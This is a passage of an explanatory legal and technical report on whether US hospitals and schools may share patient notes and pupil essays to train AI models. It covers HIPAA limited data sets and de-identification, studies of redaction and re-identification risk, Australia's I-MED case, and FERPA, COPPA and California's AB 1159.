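A limited data set is PHI from which the hospital has removed direct identifiers. Section 164.514(e) lets the hospital disclose it for research, public health or health-care operations without an authorisation or a waiver, if the recipient signs a data use agreement. NIH (2019) lists 16 kinds of identifier to remove, including names, street addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers and medical record numbers. The hospital must also remove these identifiers for patients' relatives, employers and household members.

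The data set may keep dates of birth, admission, discharge and service, along with town, state and ZIP code, according to Healthix's *HIPAA Data Reference Guide* (2016). It may also keep unique codes that are not on the list. Maria Keller's note could become "Patient K-2093, born 4 May 1961, ZIP code 44107, seen 3 March 2025 with chest pain". Exact dates are the main advantage for training because they preserve the order of events and the time between them, which a model needs to predict whether a patient will deteriorate or return to hospital.

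The recipient must promise to use the data only as agreed, protect them, report any misuse, hold its own agents to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients. The recipient does not have to be a hospital or a university. Two health lawyers quoted in HealthExec's *Healthcare AI and HIPAA compliance* call disclosure of a limited data set "perfectly permissible" for AI if the agreement and the purpose comply with HIPAA.

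A commercial developer's main difficulty is again the purpose of the work. If the work is neither public health nor part of the hospital's operations, it has to count as research, and HIPAA does not require a board to check that it does. A hospital that wants a deal can too easily decide that the work qualifies. It would do better to ask its IRB for a written opinion.

A limited data set works best for coded events, such as diagnoses, drug orders and test results. Clinical notes are harder to share this way because the hospital has to remove every name from the free text. Recorded consultations are also a poor fit, since the 16 identifiers the hospital must remove include voiceprints. The data remain PHI, so the minimum-necessary rule, the duty to notify patients of breaches and the ban on selling PHI still apply.

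### Payment for the records

Section 164.502(a)(5)(ii) bars hospitals and their contractors from selling PHI without patients' authorisation, which must state that the hospital will be paid. A sale includes licensing the data or charging for access to them. HHS explained in 2013 that payment need not be money. A free licence to the finished model might count, as might shares in the AI company or a discount on software in return for training rights. The free licence question arose in *Dinerstein v. Google*, a lawsuit over a Chicago hospital's records.

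For research, the hospital may accept a reasonable fee that covers only the cost of preparing and sending the data, including staff time and overheads. Suppose a university asks Alder for records, Alder's staff spend 100 hours preparing them at $90 an hour, and computing costs $1,000. Alder may charge $10,000. If it accepts $60,000 for the records, the extra $50,000 makes the transaction a sale, even if a board has approved the study. A grant that pays the hospital to carry out research is not a sale, because the funder is paying for the work.

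Alder may also pay a contractor that handles PHI on its behalf. The ban does not cover properly de-identified data, so companies that want to pay hospitals for records usually ask for de-identified ones.

### What HHS has said about AI

HHS has not issued a HIPAA rule on AI training. It came closest in January 2025, when it proposed to rewrite the Security Rule, the part of HIPAA on protecting electronic PHI. In the preamble, HHS wrote that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a hospital or its contractor maintains. On that view, a model that contains PHI needs the same protection as the database it was trained on.

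The proposal would also have required hospitals to map their networks and keep an inventory of their technology, which HHS expected to include AI software that handles PHI. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* lists further requirements, including multi-factor authentication, wider encryption, more detailed risk analyses and closer oversight of contractors.

Hospitals objected to the cost. In December 2025 a group of health-care organisations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal, according to The HIPAA Journal. Paula Stannard, director of HHS's Office for Civil Rights, later told a conference that her office was still reading 4,700 comments and had not decided which changes to adopt, TechTarget reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS then moved the expected date of a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and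 reclassified the project as a long-term action.

In November 2026, software makers were still asking what some of the proposed requirements meant. EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) objected that HHS wanted encryption to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The proposal is not yet binding, but the existing Security Rule is. Stannard said in April 2026 that the existing rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). The risks her office named include leaks, corrupted training data and the exposure of PHI to companies without a business associate agreement. A hospital must include its AI training systems in the risk analysis that the rule requires.

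The Privacy Rule changes of November 2026 take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office. They do little for AI developers. Gayed notes that a new permission in section 164.506(c)(6) lets hospitals disclose PHI to social services agencies, community organisations and similar bodies to coordinate an individual patient's care. An AI company could not use it to collect a training set.

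### Three requests to Alder

Suppose three teams approach Alder. Its own doctors want a model that warns nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI company from the earlier example still wants all 1.36 million notes to train a discharge-letter model that it will sell to other hospitals. A university team with a federal grant wants 90,000 notes on patients with heart failure to study which patients return to hospital, and it plans to publish its findings.

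| | Sepsis model | Company's discharge-letter model | University study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route | Alder's own operations, section 164.506 | Patients' authorisation, section 164.508 | Research waiver, section 164.512(i) |
| Who decides | Alder | Each patient | IRB, then Alder |
| Records | Vital signs, tests and drug orders of 40,000 inpatients | About 272,000 notes, if one patient in five signs | 90,000 notes |
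| Payment | Alder may pay a contractor | The company may pay Alder if the form discloses it | Alder's costs only |
| Likely point of failure | Alder later licenses the model to other hospitals | Too few patients sign, or the form is vague | The team shares the model's weights |

Alder can start the sepsis project soonest. The project excludes the other 144,000 patients because they were never inpatients, and it excludes the notes because the doctors expect to reach their target without them. If a contractor hosts the training, Alder needs a business associate agreement that limits the model to Alder's use. Licensing the model to others would be a new purpose, and Alder would first have to find out whether the weights contain PHI.

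The company could become Alder's business associate and train a discharge-letter model for Alder alone. That might suit Alder, but the company wants a product for the whole market, and under the narrow reading of HIPAA it needs patients' authorisations to build one. If a fifth of the 184,000 patients agreed, the company could use the notes of 36,800 people, and it may decide that those notes are not worth the cost of writing to all the patients.

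The university might prefer a limited data set, which would not require a HIPAA waiver. But suppose each note contains two direct identifiers and Alder's software catches 97.7% of them, the rate a detector achieved for identifying details in tutoring transcripts. The software would miss about 4,100 of the 180,000 identifiers, so the file would not qualify as a limited data set. With a waiver, Alder may disclose the notes even though some names remain, if the IRB's approval covers those names. The IRB must also consider consent under the Common Rule, because the grant is federal and the university department is outside HIPAA.

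Alder can therefore approve the sepsis model and refer the university to the IRB. The company's remaining option is to remove enough identifying detail from the notes that HIPAA no longer applies.

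## Removing identifiers from medical records

HIPAA would let Alder sell de-identified notes to the AI company without asking patients or a board, although other limits, such as the Justice Department's rule, would still apply. Section 164.514 (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*) allows two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital deletes every identifier on a fixed list. Under Expert Determination, a specialist determines that the risk of someone identifying a patient is very small.

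HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains both methods and states that neither eliminates the risk of identification. HHS still lists the guidance as final, although it predates today's language models.

### Safe Harbor

The list has 18 items. Twelve are numbers and electronic addresses: telephone, fax, Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses. The rest are names, places, dates, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints, full-face photographs, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. As with a limited data set, identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members must also be removed. Parts of identifiers count too, so a file containing patients' initials does not meet the standard.

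Places, dates and ages have their own rules:

- **Places.** The hospital deletes every place smaller than a state. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover, and otherwise it writes 000. HHS found 17 areas below that limit in the 2000 census and expects hospitals to check newer figures.
- **Dates.** Only the year may stay.
- **Ages.** Ages up to 89 may stay. Everyone older goes into one group, "90 or older", and the hospital must hide any year that would reveal the exact age. If a patient born in 1910 came for treatment in 2010, HHS would have the hospital give the year of birth as "on or before 1920".

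Maria Keller's note would become "Patient aged 63, ZIP code 441, seen in 2025 with chest pain".

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS's examples of identifying information include a description of the patient as a former president of the state university and a birth of so many babies at once that newspapers reported it. A hospital also fails this condition if someone has told it that the recipient can identify patients. But knowing that researchers have re-identified patients elsewhere does not count as actual knowledge, so such studies do not by themselves stop Alder from using Safe Harbor.

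Doctors' names may stay, because the list covers patients and the people around them.

### Expert Determination

The expert must know the statistical methods for making data unidentifiable, but HHS requires no particular degree or certificate. The expert has to find that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information. HHS describes the work roughly as follows:

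1. The expert looks for traits that someone could match to a source that names people. A birth date never changes and appears in public registers, so it carries a high risk. A blood glucose reading varies and rarely leaves the hospital.
2. The expert estimates how many people share each combination of traits.
3. Where too few people share one, the expert has the hospital delete the detail, make it coarser or alter it slightly.
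4. The expert measures the risk again, repeats the changes if necessary, and documents the methods and results, which HHS may ask to see.

Using less specific details can greatly reduce the risk of re-identifying patients. HHS cites estimates that more than half of US residents have a unique combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code, while about 0.04% have a unique combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code. If Alder's 184,000 patients are typical, the first combination would be unique for more than 92,000 of them and the second for about 74.

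Experts often measure this risk using k-anonymity, where k is the number of people who share the same combination of traits. If k is 3, someone who knows those traits has a one-in-three chance of picking the right record. The table shows six invented patients before and after Alder makes their details less precise.

| Patient | Exact traits | k | Coarser traits | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller | 63, female, 44107 | 1 | Sixties, female, 441 | 3 |
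| B | 66, female, 44118 | 1 | Sixties, female, 441 | 3 |
| C | 61, female, 44102 | 1 | Sixties, female, 441 | 3 |
| D | 34, male, 44107 | 1 | Thirties, male, 441 | 2 |
| E | 38, male, 44120 | 1 | Thirties, male, 441 | 2 |
| F | 91, male, 44106 | 1 | 90 or older, male, 441 | 1 |

Patient F is still alone in his group, so Alder deletes his row. The smallest remaining group has two people, which makes the file 2-anonymous. But if all three women had breast cancer, a neighbour who knew that Maria was in the file would still learn her diagnosis, even without knowing which row was hers.

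HIPAA sets no minimum for k, and HHS declines to name one, but an expert can use limits that other authorities have chosen. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of medical AI systems that consult outside models, counts a patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer people in a hospital registry match the details disclosed. It takes that limit from the US agency that runs Medicare, which suppresses any count below 11. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a maximum risk of 0.09, or about one in 11, from Ontario's privacy commissioner.

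Because the test concerns an anticipated recipient, the expert may consider a contract that limits who sees the data and forbids re-identification. A file may therefore be safe to share with one company but not to post on a public website. Some experts also put an end date on their certificates, because re-identification becomes easier as computers improve and more personal information becomes available.

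### What the model loses

In tables, the identifiers are in labelled columns, so they are easy to find. Removing them mainly loses information about timing. Suppose Maria came back on 12 March 2025 with a blood clot in her lung, nine days after her first visit. Under Safe Harbor, both entries would show only the year 2025, and a model could not determine from the dates whether nine days or nine months had passed.

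An expert can approve shifting dates instead of removing them. Alder moves all of Maria's dates by the same random number of days, say 117, so that her visits fall on 28 June and 7 July. This keeps the nine-day gap between visits but loses the season and the day of the week, which matter for a model of influenza or weekend staffing. Date shifting is risky under Safe Harbor because HHS does not allow derivatives of the listed identifiers.

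In free text, an identifier may look like something else. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. Software that flags too much text deletes medical content. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a free de-identification tool, cites a review by physicians in which most wrongly flagged passages changed the clinical meaning of the note. Blanking out names also makes it impossible to follow one patient or doctor through a record, so the tool replaces each name with a realistic substitute and uses the same one throughout a patient's notes.

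*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of using language models to remove identifiers, warns that the models may change clinically relevant facts when they rewrite a note. It proposes a measure of these errors because the usual scores count only identifiers.

Scans contain identifiers in the file's metadata and sometimes in the image itself, where a machine has printed the patient's name. Deleting all the text from an X-ray can also delete the letter that marks the left or right side. Software can reconstruct a face from a detailed head scan, so careful hospitals also remove the facial surface, which makes the scan somewhat less useful for models that analyze the eyes, jaw or sinuses.

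Recordings are the hardest to de-identify because a voice can itself identify the speaker. *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (2026) mentions RedactOR, a tool that processes both clinical text and audio. The simplest solution is to share a de-identified transcript and withhold the recording. A model for drafting notes loses little without the audio, but a model meant to detect breathlessness or slurred speech needs it.

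### How many identifiers the software misses

If each of Alder's original 1.5 million notes holds 10 identifiers and software catches 99% of them, the software would miss 150,000 of the 15 million identifiers. If the errors are independent, each note has a 90.4% chance (0.99^10) of losing all its identifiers, so about 9.6% of the notes would still contain at least one. That is about 130,000 of the 1.36 million notes that remain after sorting.

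The result looks worse when counted by patient than by note. With an average of seven and a half notes, each patient has 75 identifiers in the file, and about 53% of patients would have at least one left after removal. If the file links each patient's notes, one remaining name identifies the whole history.

Ten identifiers per note is only an assumption, and real notes vary widely. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, the independent researcher Burkin (2026) tested software on intensive-care nursing notes that averaged fewer than one identifier each and on discharge summaries that averaged 59. Burkin had inserted invented names and dates into the discharge summaries. The software combined fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model that runs on a single graphics card, so no text had to leave the hospital. At its most sensitive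 setting, the software found 98.9% of the identifiers in the nursing notes and 95.3% in the discharge summaries. But only about 54% of the passages it flagged in the nursing notes were identifiers. A stricter setting raised that share to 83% but lowered the share of identifiers found to 96.5%.

Burkin also found that accuracy on one kind of document is a poor guide to accuracy on another. An existing clinical model found 73.8% of the identifiers in the discharge summaries, against 96.1% in the nursing notes, mainly because it missed most names that appeared without a clue such as "Dr". Asking the language model to check its own findings made the results worse, because it discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers.

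Local jargon causes another kind of error. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital that contained 5,322 identifiers, most of them dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score, finding 96.0% of the identifiers, and 88.3% of its removals were correct. TiDE, an older Stanford tool, found 75.9%, although the team ran it without the list of patients' real details that it normally uses.

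Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed, 61 were local terms, such as building names or "TCH" for the hospital. After the team listed such categories in its instructions, the model missed only 13 of these terms. The team wrote those instructions after studying errors in the same notes, so another hospital should expect a smaller gain.

The human answer key had gaps too. The models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them found that all were identifiers. The team then corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreement. With the original instructions, Sonnet's score on those notes fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. Any accuracy figure a vendor quotes therefore depends on how carefully someone marked the test notes.

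Some of these misses matter less than others. HIPAA does not require a hospital to remove the names of its staff, and the AI company learns little from the name of a building at Alder if it already knows that the notes come from Alder. *Morpheus* (2026), a study of Greek notes, distinguishes the more serious misses from the less serious ones. The software removed 96.59% of 7,937 identifiers, yet 42% of the 500 notes kept at least one, almost exactly what the independence formula predicts for notes with 16 identifiers each. But 73% of the surviving identifiers named or located a hospital, often in its letterhead. No patient's full name, telephone number or date of birth survived, and only three notes kept a complete detail linked to the patient.

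If Alder's misses followed the same pattern, about 1,900 of its 130,000 imperfect notes would contain a complete patient detail. Alder should also check its errors by demographic group, because *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) cites evidence that de-identification works less well for some groups.

Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove the listed identifiers wherever they are recognisable, and HHS's guidance makes no allowance for a 1% error. On a plain reading, Alder could not use Safe Harbor for a file in which its own tests had found names. An expert might still be able to approve the file, because the risk of identifying a patient may be very small even if a few details remain.

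Realistic substitutes, like those in the tutoring transcripts, make it harder to tell which names the software missed. If it replaces 99% of names with invented ones, any name a reader sees has only a 1% chance of being real.

### Identifying patients from cleaned notes

A medical record with every listed identifier removed still describes the patient's illness. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, which tested software at a UK hospital group, notes that redaction accuracy does not measure the risk of re-identification. That risk also depends on how unusual the remaining text is.

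In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients could be re-identified from their medical notes after identifiers were removed. They cleaned 222,949 notes on 170,283 NYU Langone patients with Philter, a widely used tool. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient from the cleaned text: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the neighbourhood was rich or poor, and the type of insurance. They looked up everyone in the patient database who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

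The best attack chose the right patient 0.34% of the time, or roughly 58 times in a test set of about 17,000 patients. That is 37 times the success rate of guessing the most common value for each fact (0.0091%). The model guessed sex correctly in more than 99.7% of cases, and it did better than chance on all six facts after only 1,000 training examples.

In a further test, the model scored 82.8% at predicting a patient's borough from the original notes, 78.4% from the cleaned notes, and 58.6% from the diagnosis alone, where 50% is guessing. Cleaning had removed little of the information about where people lived. Some of that information came from the diagnoses, which are necessary for training a medical model.

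Straight Arrow News' *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret* overstates the result when it reports that the team found re-identification "trivial". The attackers in the experiment had the hospital's complete patient list and thousands of its original records to learn from, which an outsider would rarely have, and they could not tell which 58 of their 17,000 picks were right. The article also describes AI singling out a pregnant woman who liked horse riding, but the paper presents her as an invented example.

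A common objection is that people seldom try to re-identify patients outside research. Jiang and colleagues reply that even a small probability matters to patients with rare or stigmatised conditions, and that small rates add up. A re-identification rate of 0.34% would mean about 170 people in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of hospital records. They extend the rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and estimate more than 800,000, but that would require attackers to hold de-identified notes on all 278 million.

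Their stronger reply is that the experiment probably understates what a determined attacker could do. The experiment used a small model and random picks. A real attacker could combine voter lists and data from earlier breaches, or have an AI agent search the web for each patient. Safe Harbor would also have let the hospital keep the year of the note, which the model had to guess.

Other experiments give limited support to the point about web searches. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), language models with web access linked 6 of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to the scientists' published work. The scientists had described projects that they later published, whereas few patients publish their medical histories. Newspapers sometimes publish details of them, however. Palacios and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which news reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named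 patients to hospital records in Washington State.

Attackers who have more information succeed more often. *DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Weill Cornell in which a language model tried to match redacted notes to patients. It succeeded for 9% of notes even after the best tool had masked every identifier it could find. This rate is not comparable with NYU's because the two attacks used different methods and matched against different data.

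These studies show what an attacker could do under favourable conditions, but none measures how often anyone tries. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* considers past attacks together with the safeguards around the data, particularly the UK's secure environments, and gives examples of free-text research that such controls have made possible. For a hospital, a 0.34% average may be tolerable if the notes go to one vetted company under contract, and unacceptable if they go into a file that anyone can buy. Even in the first case, an expert should assess patients with rare diseases separately, because the average hides their risk. Jiang and colleagues add that the same caution should apply to a model trained on the notes, because it may memorise them.

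### I-MED and Harrison.ai

Australia's privacy regulator has examined a large transfer of de-identified scans for AI training. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED, the country's largest radiology provider, gave Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million patient studies (complete imaging sessions) and a similar number of reports. Annalise.ai was then a joint venture between I-MED and the AI company Harrison.ai, which now fully owns it, according to I-MED Radiology's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai*. I-MED did not tell patients or ask for their consent.

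After press reports in September 2024, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) began preliminary inquiries. Carter and Prictor (2024) wrote in *An imaging company gave its patients’ X-rays and CT scans* that angry patients were reportedly avoiding I-MED.

The regulator published its findings on 31 July 2025. I-MED had separated the data from its main records, searched the data with text-recognition software, and replaced patient numbers, names, addresses and telephone numbers with codes computed from them, a technique called hashing. It had also shifted dates at random, grouped unusual values into broad categories, and redacted text in the scans and near their edges. The contract prohibited Annalise.ai from making patients identifiable and from disclosing or publishing the data. It also required Annalise.ai to store the data securely and to tell I-MED if it received any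 personal information by mistake.

Very few such mistakes occurred, though the OAIC gives no exact figure. Annalise.ai reported them, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material. OAIC staff found no identifiable information in the samples they reviewed.

Under Australian law, the test is whether a person is "reasonably identifiable" in the circumstances, taking into account the cost and difficulty of identifying them. The commissioner, Carly Kind, relied on both I-MED's data governance and what it had deleted in concluding that the risk of identification was low enough for the data to fall outside the Privacy Act. Consent was therefore not required, and she closed the inquiries.

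The decision is useful but limited, because it followed preliminary inquiries and a clean sample cannot give a reliable error rate for 30 million studies. The OAIC says its report is not an endorsement of I-MED's practices and that it may still open an investigation. Under the European test, the same file might still count as personal data.

In the United States, I-MED's file would probably have failed HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, because HHS treats codes computed from patients' details as identifiers. An expert could have approved the codes if I-MED had kept the hashing keys to itself.

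Alder would also need an expert for its 1.36 million notes. Staff could first mark the identifiers in 1,000 notes by hand and compare them with the software's results. If the software caught 99% of 10,000 identifiers, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points, assuming independent errors. The expert would then have to decide whether the remaining identifiers, hidden among invented ones, pose a very small risk if this company receives the notes. The expert should probably say no if the company insists on the right to resell the notes, but would have a much stronger case for approval if it agrees to work on them inside Alder's own system.

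## Sharing pupil and student records in the United States

FERPA, rather than HIPAA, governs the release of Birch's 150,000 essays, so HIPAA's Safe Harbor and Expert Determination methods do not apply. The essays are education records under FERPA because each one relates directly to a pupil and the software supplier keeps it on the district's behalf. The marks and the teachers' comments are education records too. FERPA generally forbids a school to disclose identifiable information from such records without written consent. Section 99.31 of the U.S. Department of Education's *34 CFR Part 99* lists the exceptions, none of which mentions AI.

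### Written consent

Parents give consent until the pupil turns 18 or enters college, after which the student does. The consent form must be signed and dated, specify the records, state the purpose, and name the recipient or the kind of recipient. An electronic signature is enough if it identifies the signer and shows that they approve. The school must give a parent who asks a copy of the records it disclosed.

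FERPA requires less of the form than HIPAA does, and the form need not have an expiry date or tell parents how to withdraw consent. Giving the purpose as "improving learning" might seem to meet the rule on a careless reading, but few parents would understand from it that a company planned to train a marking program and sell it to other districts. Birch should state that plan plainly and mention that the company will share the trained model, because anyone who receives identifiable records under FERPA may not pass them on without further consent, and a model can sometimes reproduce its training data.

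Consent would be a suitable legal basis for the company's request, but it would shrink the dataset. If the parents of 6,000 of Birch's 20,000 pupils agreed, the company would receive about 45,000 essays. As with patients' authorisations, the families who reply may not be typical.

### Contractors as school officials

Schools mostly rely on the "school official" exception when they share data with software suppliers. A contractor qualifies if it does work the school would otherwise give to employees, is under the school's direct control in how it uses and keeps the records, and uses them only for the purpose they were shared for. Each year, the school must tell parents whom it counts as a school official and what it counts as a legitimate educational interest.

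Birch could use this exception to hire a company to build a marking program for its own teachers, since teachers would otherwise mark the essays. The regulations do not define "direct control". Schools usually rely on the contract to show it. A convincing contract would let Birch choose which essays the company sees, inspect how the company uses them and order it to delete them.

However, the AI company wants to sell its program to other districts. It can argue, as vendors do under HIPAA, that a better product also serves Birch, but that argument is weaker here because Birch's employees would not otherwise build a product for the market. The existing essay supplier also cannot forward its files to the AI company without consent, unless it acts on Birch's behalf under another FERPA exception.

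### The studies exception and the letter of February 2026

FERPA also lets a school share identifiable records with an organisation that conducts a study "for, or on behalf of" schools. The study's purpose must be to develop, validate or administer predictive tests, to administer student aid programmes, or to improve instruction. Under the first purpose, for example, the sponsor of an admissions test could check whether scores predict first-year marks.

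On 5 February 2026 the U.S. Department of Education (2026) wrote to college presidents that this exception is "narrowly construed" and limited to those three purposes. The letter concerned the National Study of Learning, Voting, and Engagement (NSLVE), which Tufts University runs to measure how many students register and vote. Colleges authorised the National Student Clearinghouse, which holds their enrolment data, to have their students matched with public voting records. The Clearinghouse then removed identifying details and sent the files to Tufts.

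The department objected that colleges seemed to be using the studies exception to share information on students who had opted out of releasing it. It preliminarily concluded that the study did not meet the exception's requirements. It warned that any college using the study's 2026 data could be found in violation, and reminded colleges that the department can withhold federal payments.

Tufts defended the study in a reply on 20 February and paused its next reports at the department's request. On 25 February, the university learned that the Clearinghouse was ending the form colleges used to take part, according to *Update on the U.S. Department of Education Review of NSLVE* (2026) from CIRCLE, the Tufts research centre that oversees the study. As of 10 March, Tufts was still waiting for the department's decision.

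The letter carries limited weight for AI training. It contains no final finding, and a study of voting is less closely connected to instruction than a program that comments on essays. The three purposes were in the regulation long before the letter. Debevoise's *Recent Developments Relating to Voting Initiatives on Campuses* (2026) points out that the department did not address the argument that Tufts received only de-identified data, which FERPA does not protect. But the Clearinghouse withdrew before any ruling, so a developer that relies on a broad reading of the exception could lose its data mid-project.

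The AI company would be developing its own product, which is hard to describe as a study on Birch's behalf. It could argue that its marking program improves instruction by giving pupils faster feedback, and that FERPA does not require the school to initiate a study or agree with its results. But a university that tested whether automated comments help Birch's pupils revise their essays would have a much better case.

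The university would still need a written agreement stating the study's purpose, scope and duration, and the date by which the university must destroy the identifiable data. It could use the data only for that study, and only its staff with a legitimate interest could see who the pupils were. Birch would have to note the disclosure in the record of every pupil concerned. These terms suit a study with an end date, but not a company that expects to keep retraining a product.

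Directory information is the easiest exception to rule out, because essays and marks reveal far more than the facts it covers. It lets schools release facts they commonly publish, such as names, year groups, sports teams and awards, once they have told parents which facts they will release and given them time to opt out. The department also noted in its letter that it has historically barred schools from linking directory information to other details, such as race or sex, so Birch could not use this exception to attach names to marks.

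### Releasing de-identified records

Section 99.31(b) lets a school release records without consent once it has removed all personally identifiable information and reasonably determined that nobody can identify the students, taking into account its earlier releases and other reasonably available information. FERPA has no fixed list like the one in HIPAA's Safe Harbor and does not require an expert.

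Personally identifiable information includes the names of pupils and their relatives, addresses, student numbers, and dates and places of birth. It also includes anything that would let "a reasonable person in the school community" who has no personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances identify the pupil with reasonable certainty. Suppose a pupil writes about breaking a leg in last year's championship match. The test excludes a team-mate who saw it happen, but probably includes a neighbour who read about it in the local newspaper. A file can therefore contain personally identifiable information even if nobody in another state could identify the pupil from it.

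Handwriting counts as a biometric record, alongside fingerprints and voiceprints, so scans of handwritten essays cannot be shared unaltered. Birch's essays are typed, but the definition covers any measurable behavioural characteristic that software can use to recognise a person. Software can sometimes recognise writers by their style, so someone could argue that a pupil's prose is itself biometric. The examples in the regulation give that reading little support, and it would make de-identifying any essay nearly impossible.

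For education research, a school may attach a code to each record so that researchers can match records about the same student. The school cannot derive the code from personal information or reveal how it assigned the code. There is no equivalent permission for commercial development. A marking program can learn from separate essays, so Birch can omit the codes. Omitting them would do much more harm to a program that imitates learners, like StudentSim, because it needs a profile of each writer.

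The regulation also lets "a party that has received education records" release them after removing identifiers. The essay supplier could read this as permission to de-identify Birch's essays and sell them without asking. But a supplier acting as a school official must remain under the school's direct control and may use the records only for the purpose it received them for, which suggests that it needs Birch's approval before de-identifying them. The second reading fits the school official exception better, but Birch should not rely on it when one sentence in the software contract would settle the question.

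Software errors matter for schools as they do for hospitals. If each essay contains two identifying details and the software catches 97.7% of them, as in the earlier example, about 6,800 essays would keep at least one detail, assuming the errors are independent. Nearly 30% of pupils would have at least one left somewhere in their work. FERPA requires the school to remove all identifying information, so Birch could not reasonably call the file de-identified if it kept finding pupils' names in its own tests.

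### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires commercial websites and apps that knowingly collect personal information from children under 13 to obtain a parent's verifiable consent. The law applies to Birch's essay supplier but not to the district. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, amended its rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

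Under the amended rule, parents must be able to agree to the collection and use of their child's information without also agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In the notice that accompanied the rule, the FTC wrote that disclosing children's information to train or develop AI is not integral. The supplier would therefore need separate parental consent to send the AI company identifiable essays by pupils under 13. If 8,000 of Birch's pupils are under 13, about 60,000 essays, or 40% of the collection, would depend on that consent.

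The FTC's statement is about disclosure, so it does not settle whether the supplier may train its own model. The original parental consent must still cover that use, and schools commonly give that consent on parents' behalf. FTC guidance allows schools to do so only if the supplier uses the information for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose. Birch could therefore authorise an essay website for its classes, but it has no clear authority to approve training for a product that the supplier will sell elsewhere.

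The FTC had proposed to write school authorisation into the rule, which would have let suppliers use the information to improve the particular service the school had authorised. It left this out of the final version to avoid a conflict with the Education Department's planned amendments to the FERPA regulations.

The department has had that FERPA revision on its regulatory agenda for years but, through 2025, let several target dates pass without publishing a proposal. In the February letter, it relied on the existing text, which dates largely from 2008 and 2011. A district that signs a multiyear contract should provide for a change in the rules.

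### California's AB 1159

FERPA binds schools, and students cannot sue under it, so many states also regulate the companies that supply schools. California's 2014 law barred those companies from selling students' data, using it for targeted advertising or disclosing personal information, according to The Markup's *California tried to protect students' data. Tech companies found loopholes* (2026). More than twenty states followed with similar laws, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored California's new law, AB 1159.

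Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1159 on 10 September 2026. The changes for schools and preschools should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for a California law without an urgency clause. A new chapter extends similar protection to higher education from 1 July 2027. It will cover the state's college students, who number 2.9 million according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Privacy for every student*.

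AB 1159 restricts AI training by an "operator", meaning a company that knows its website or app is used for school purposes and that designed or marketed it for them (full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1159*, 2026). An operator may not knowingly train a generative AI system, or develop an AI system of any kind, using identifiable student information that its product created or gathered. The ban on developing any kind of AI system matters for Birch's request because a program that only assigns marks may not be generative. Training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning, under an existing California definition that the law adopts.

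However, the next subdivision says that the list of prohibitions, which includes the training ban, "does not prohibit" an operator from using information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" its product. Read literally, this lets a supplier train its essay tool on identifiable essays as long as the training improves the tool.

The history of the bill favours a narrower reading. In January, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1159* (2026) recorded that the bill's author had agreed to an amendment clarifying that operators could use only de-identified data to train generative tools. In June, the Senate Committee on Education's *AB 1159* (2026) described a version that allowed training on school pupils' data if it served school purposes and benefited the school. The legislature later removed that exception. If ordinary product improvement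 included training, the new ban would prohibit very little. A supplier can still use the permission to fix faults and keep the service running, and another provision lets it adapt lessons to individual pupils. But because the legislature left both provisions in the text, suppliers could still argue in court for the broader reading.

**De-identified information.** An operator may use de-identified student information to improve its own educational products, and may share aggregated de-identified information to develop educational products elsewhere. The information must not reasonably identify a person, a household or a school, a stricter standard than FERPA's. An essay that names the school's mascot might therefore not qualify as de-identified.

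Before using the data, the operator must also make its de-identification method available for the school to review, and must follow the school's own policy if there is one. If the school reviews the method, the operator may proceed only if the school finds it sufficient. The school does not have to review the method, and the operator may proceed if it gets no response. A small district without the staff to judge such methods could still adopt a written policy, which would bind the operator without a review.

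The conditions that give the school a role were added after the June version. The Senate committee's staff had questioned how far schools could oversee the process. Los Angeles Unified, the state's largest school district, also raised concerns about the definition at a hearing on 22 June, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026).

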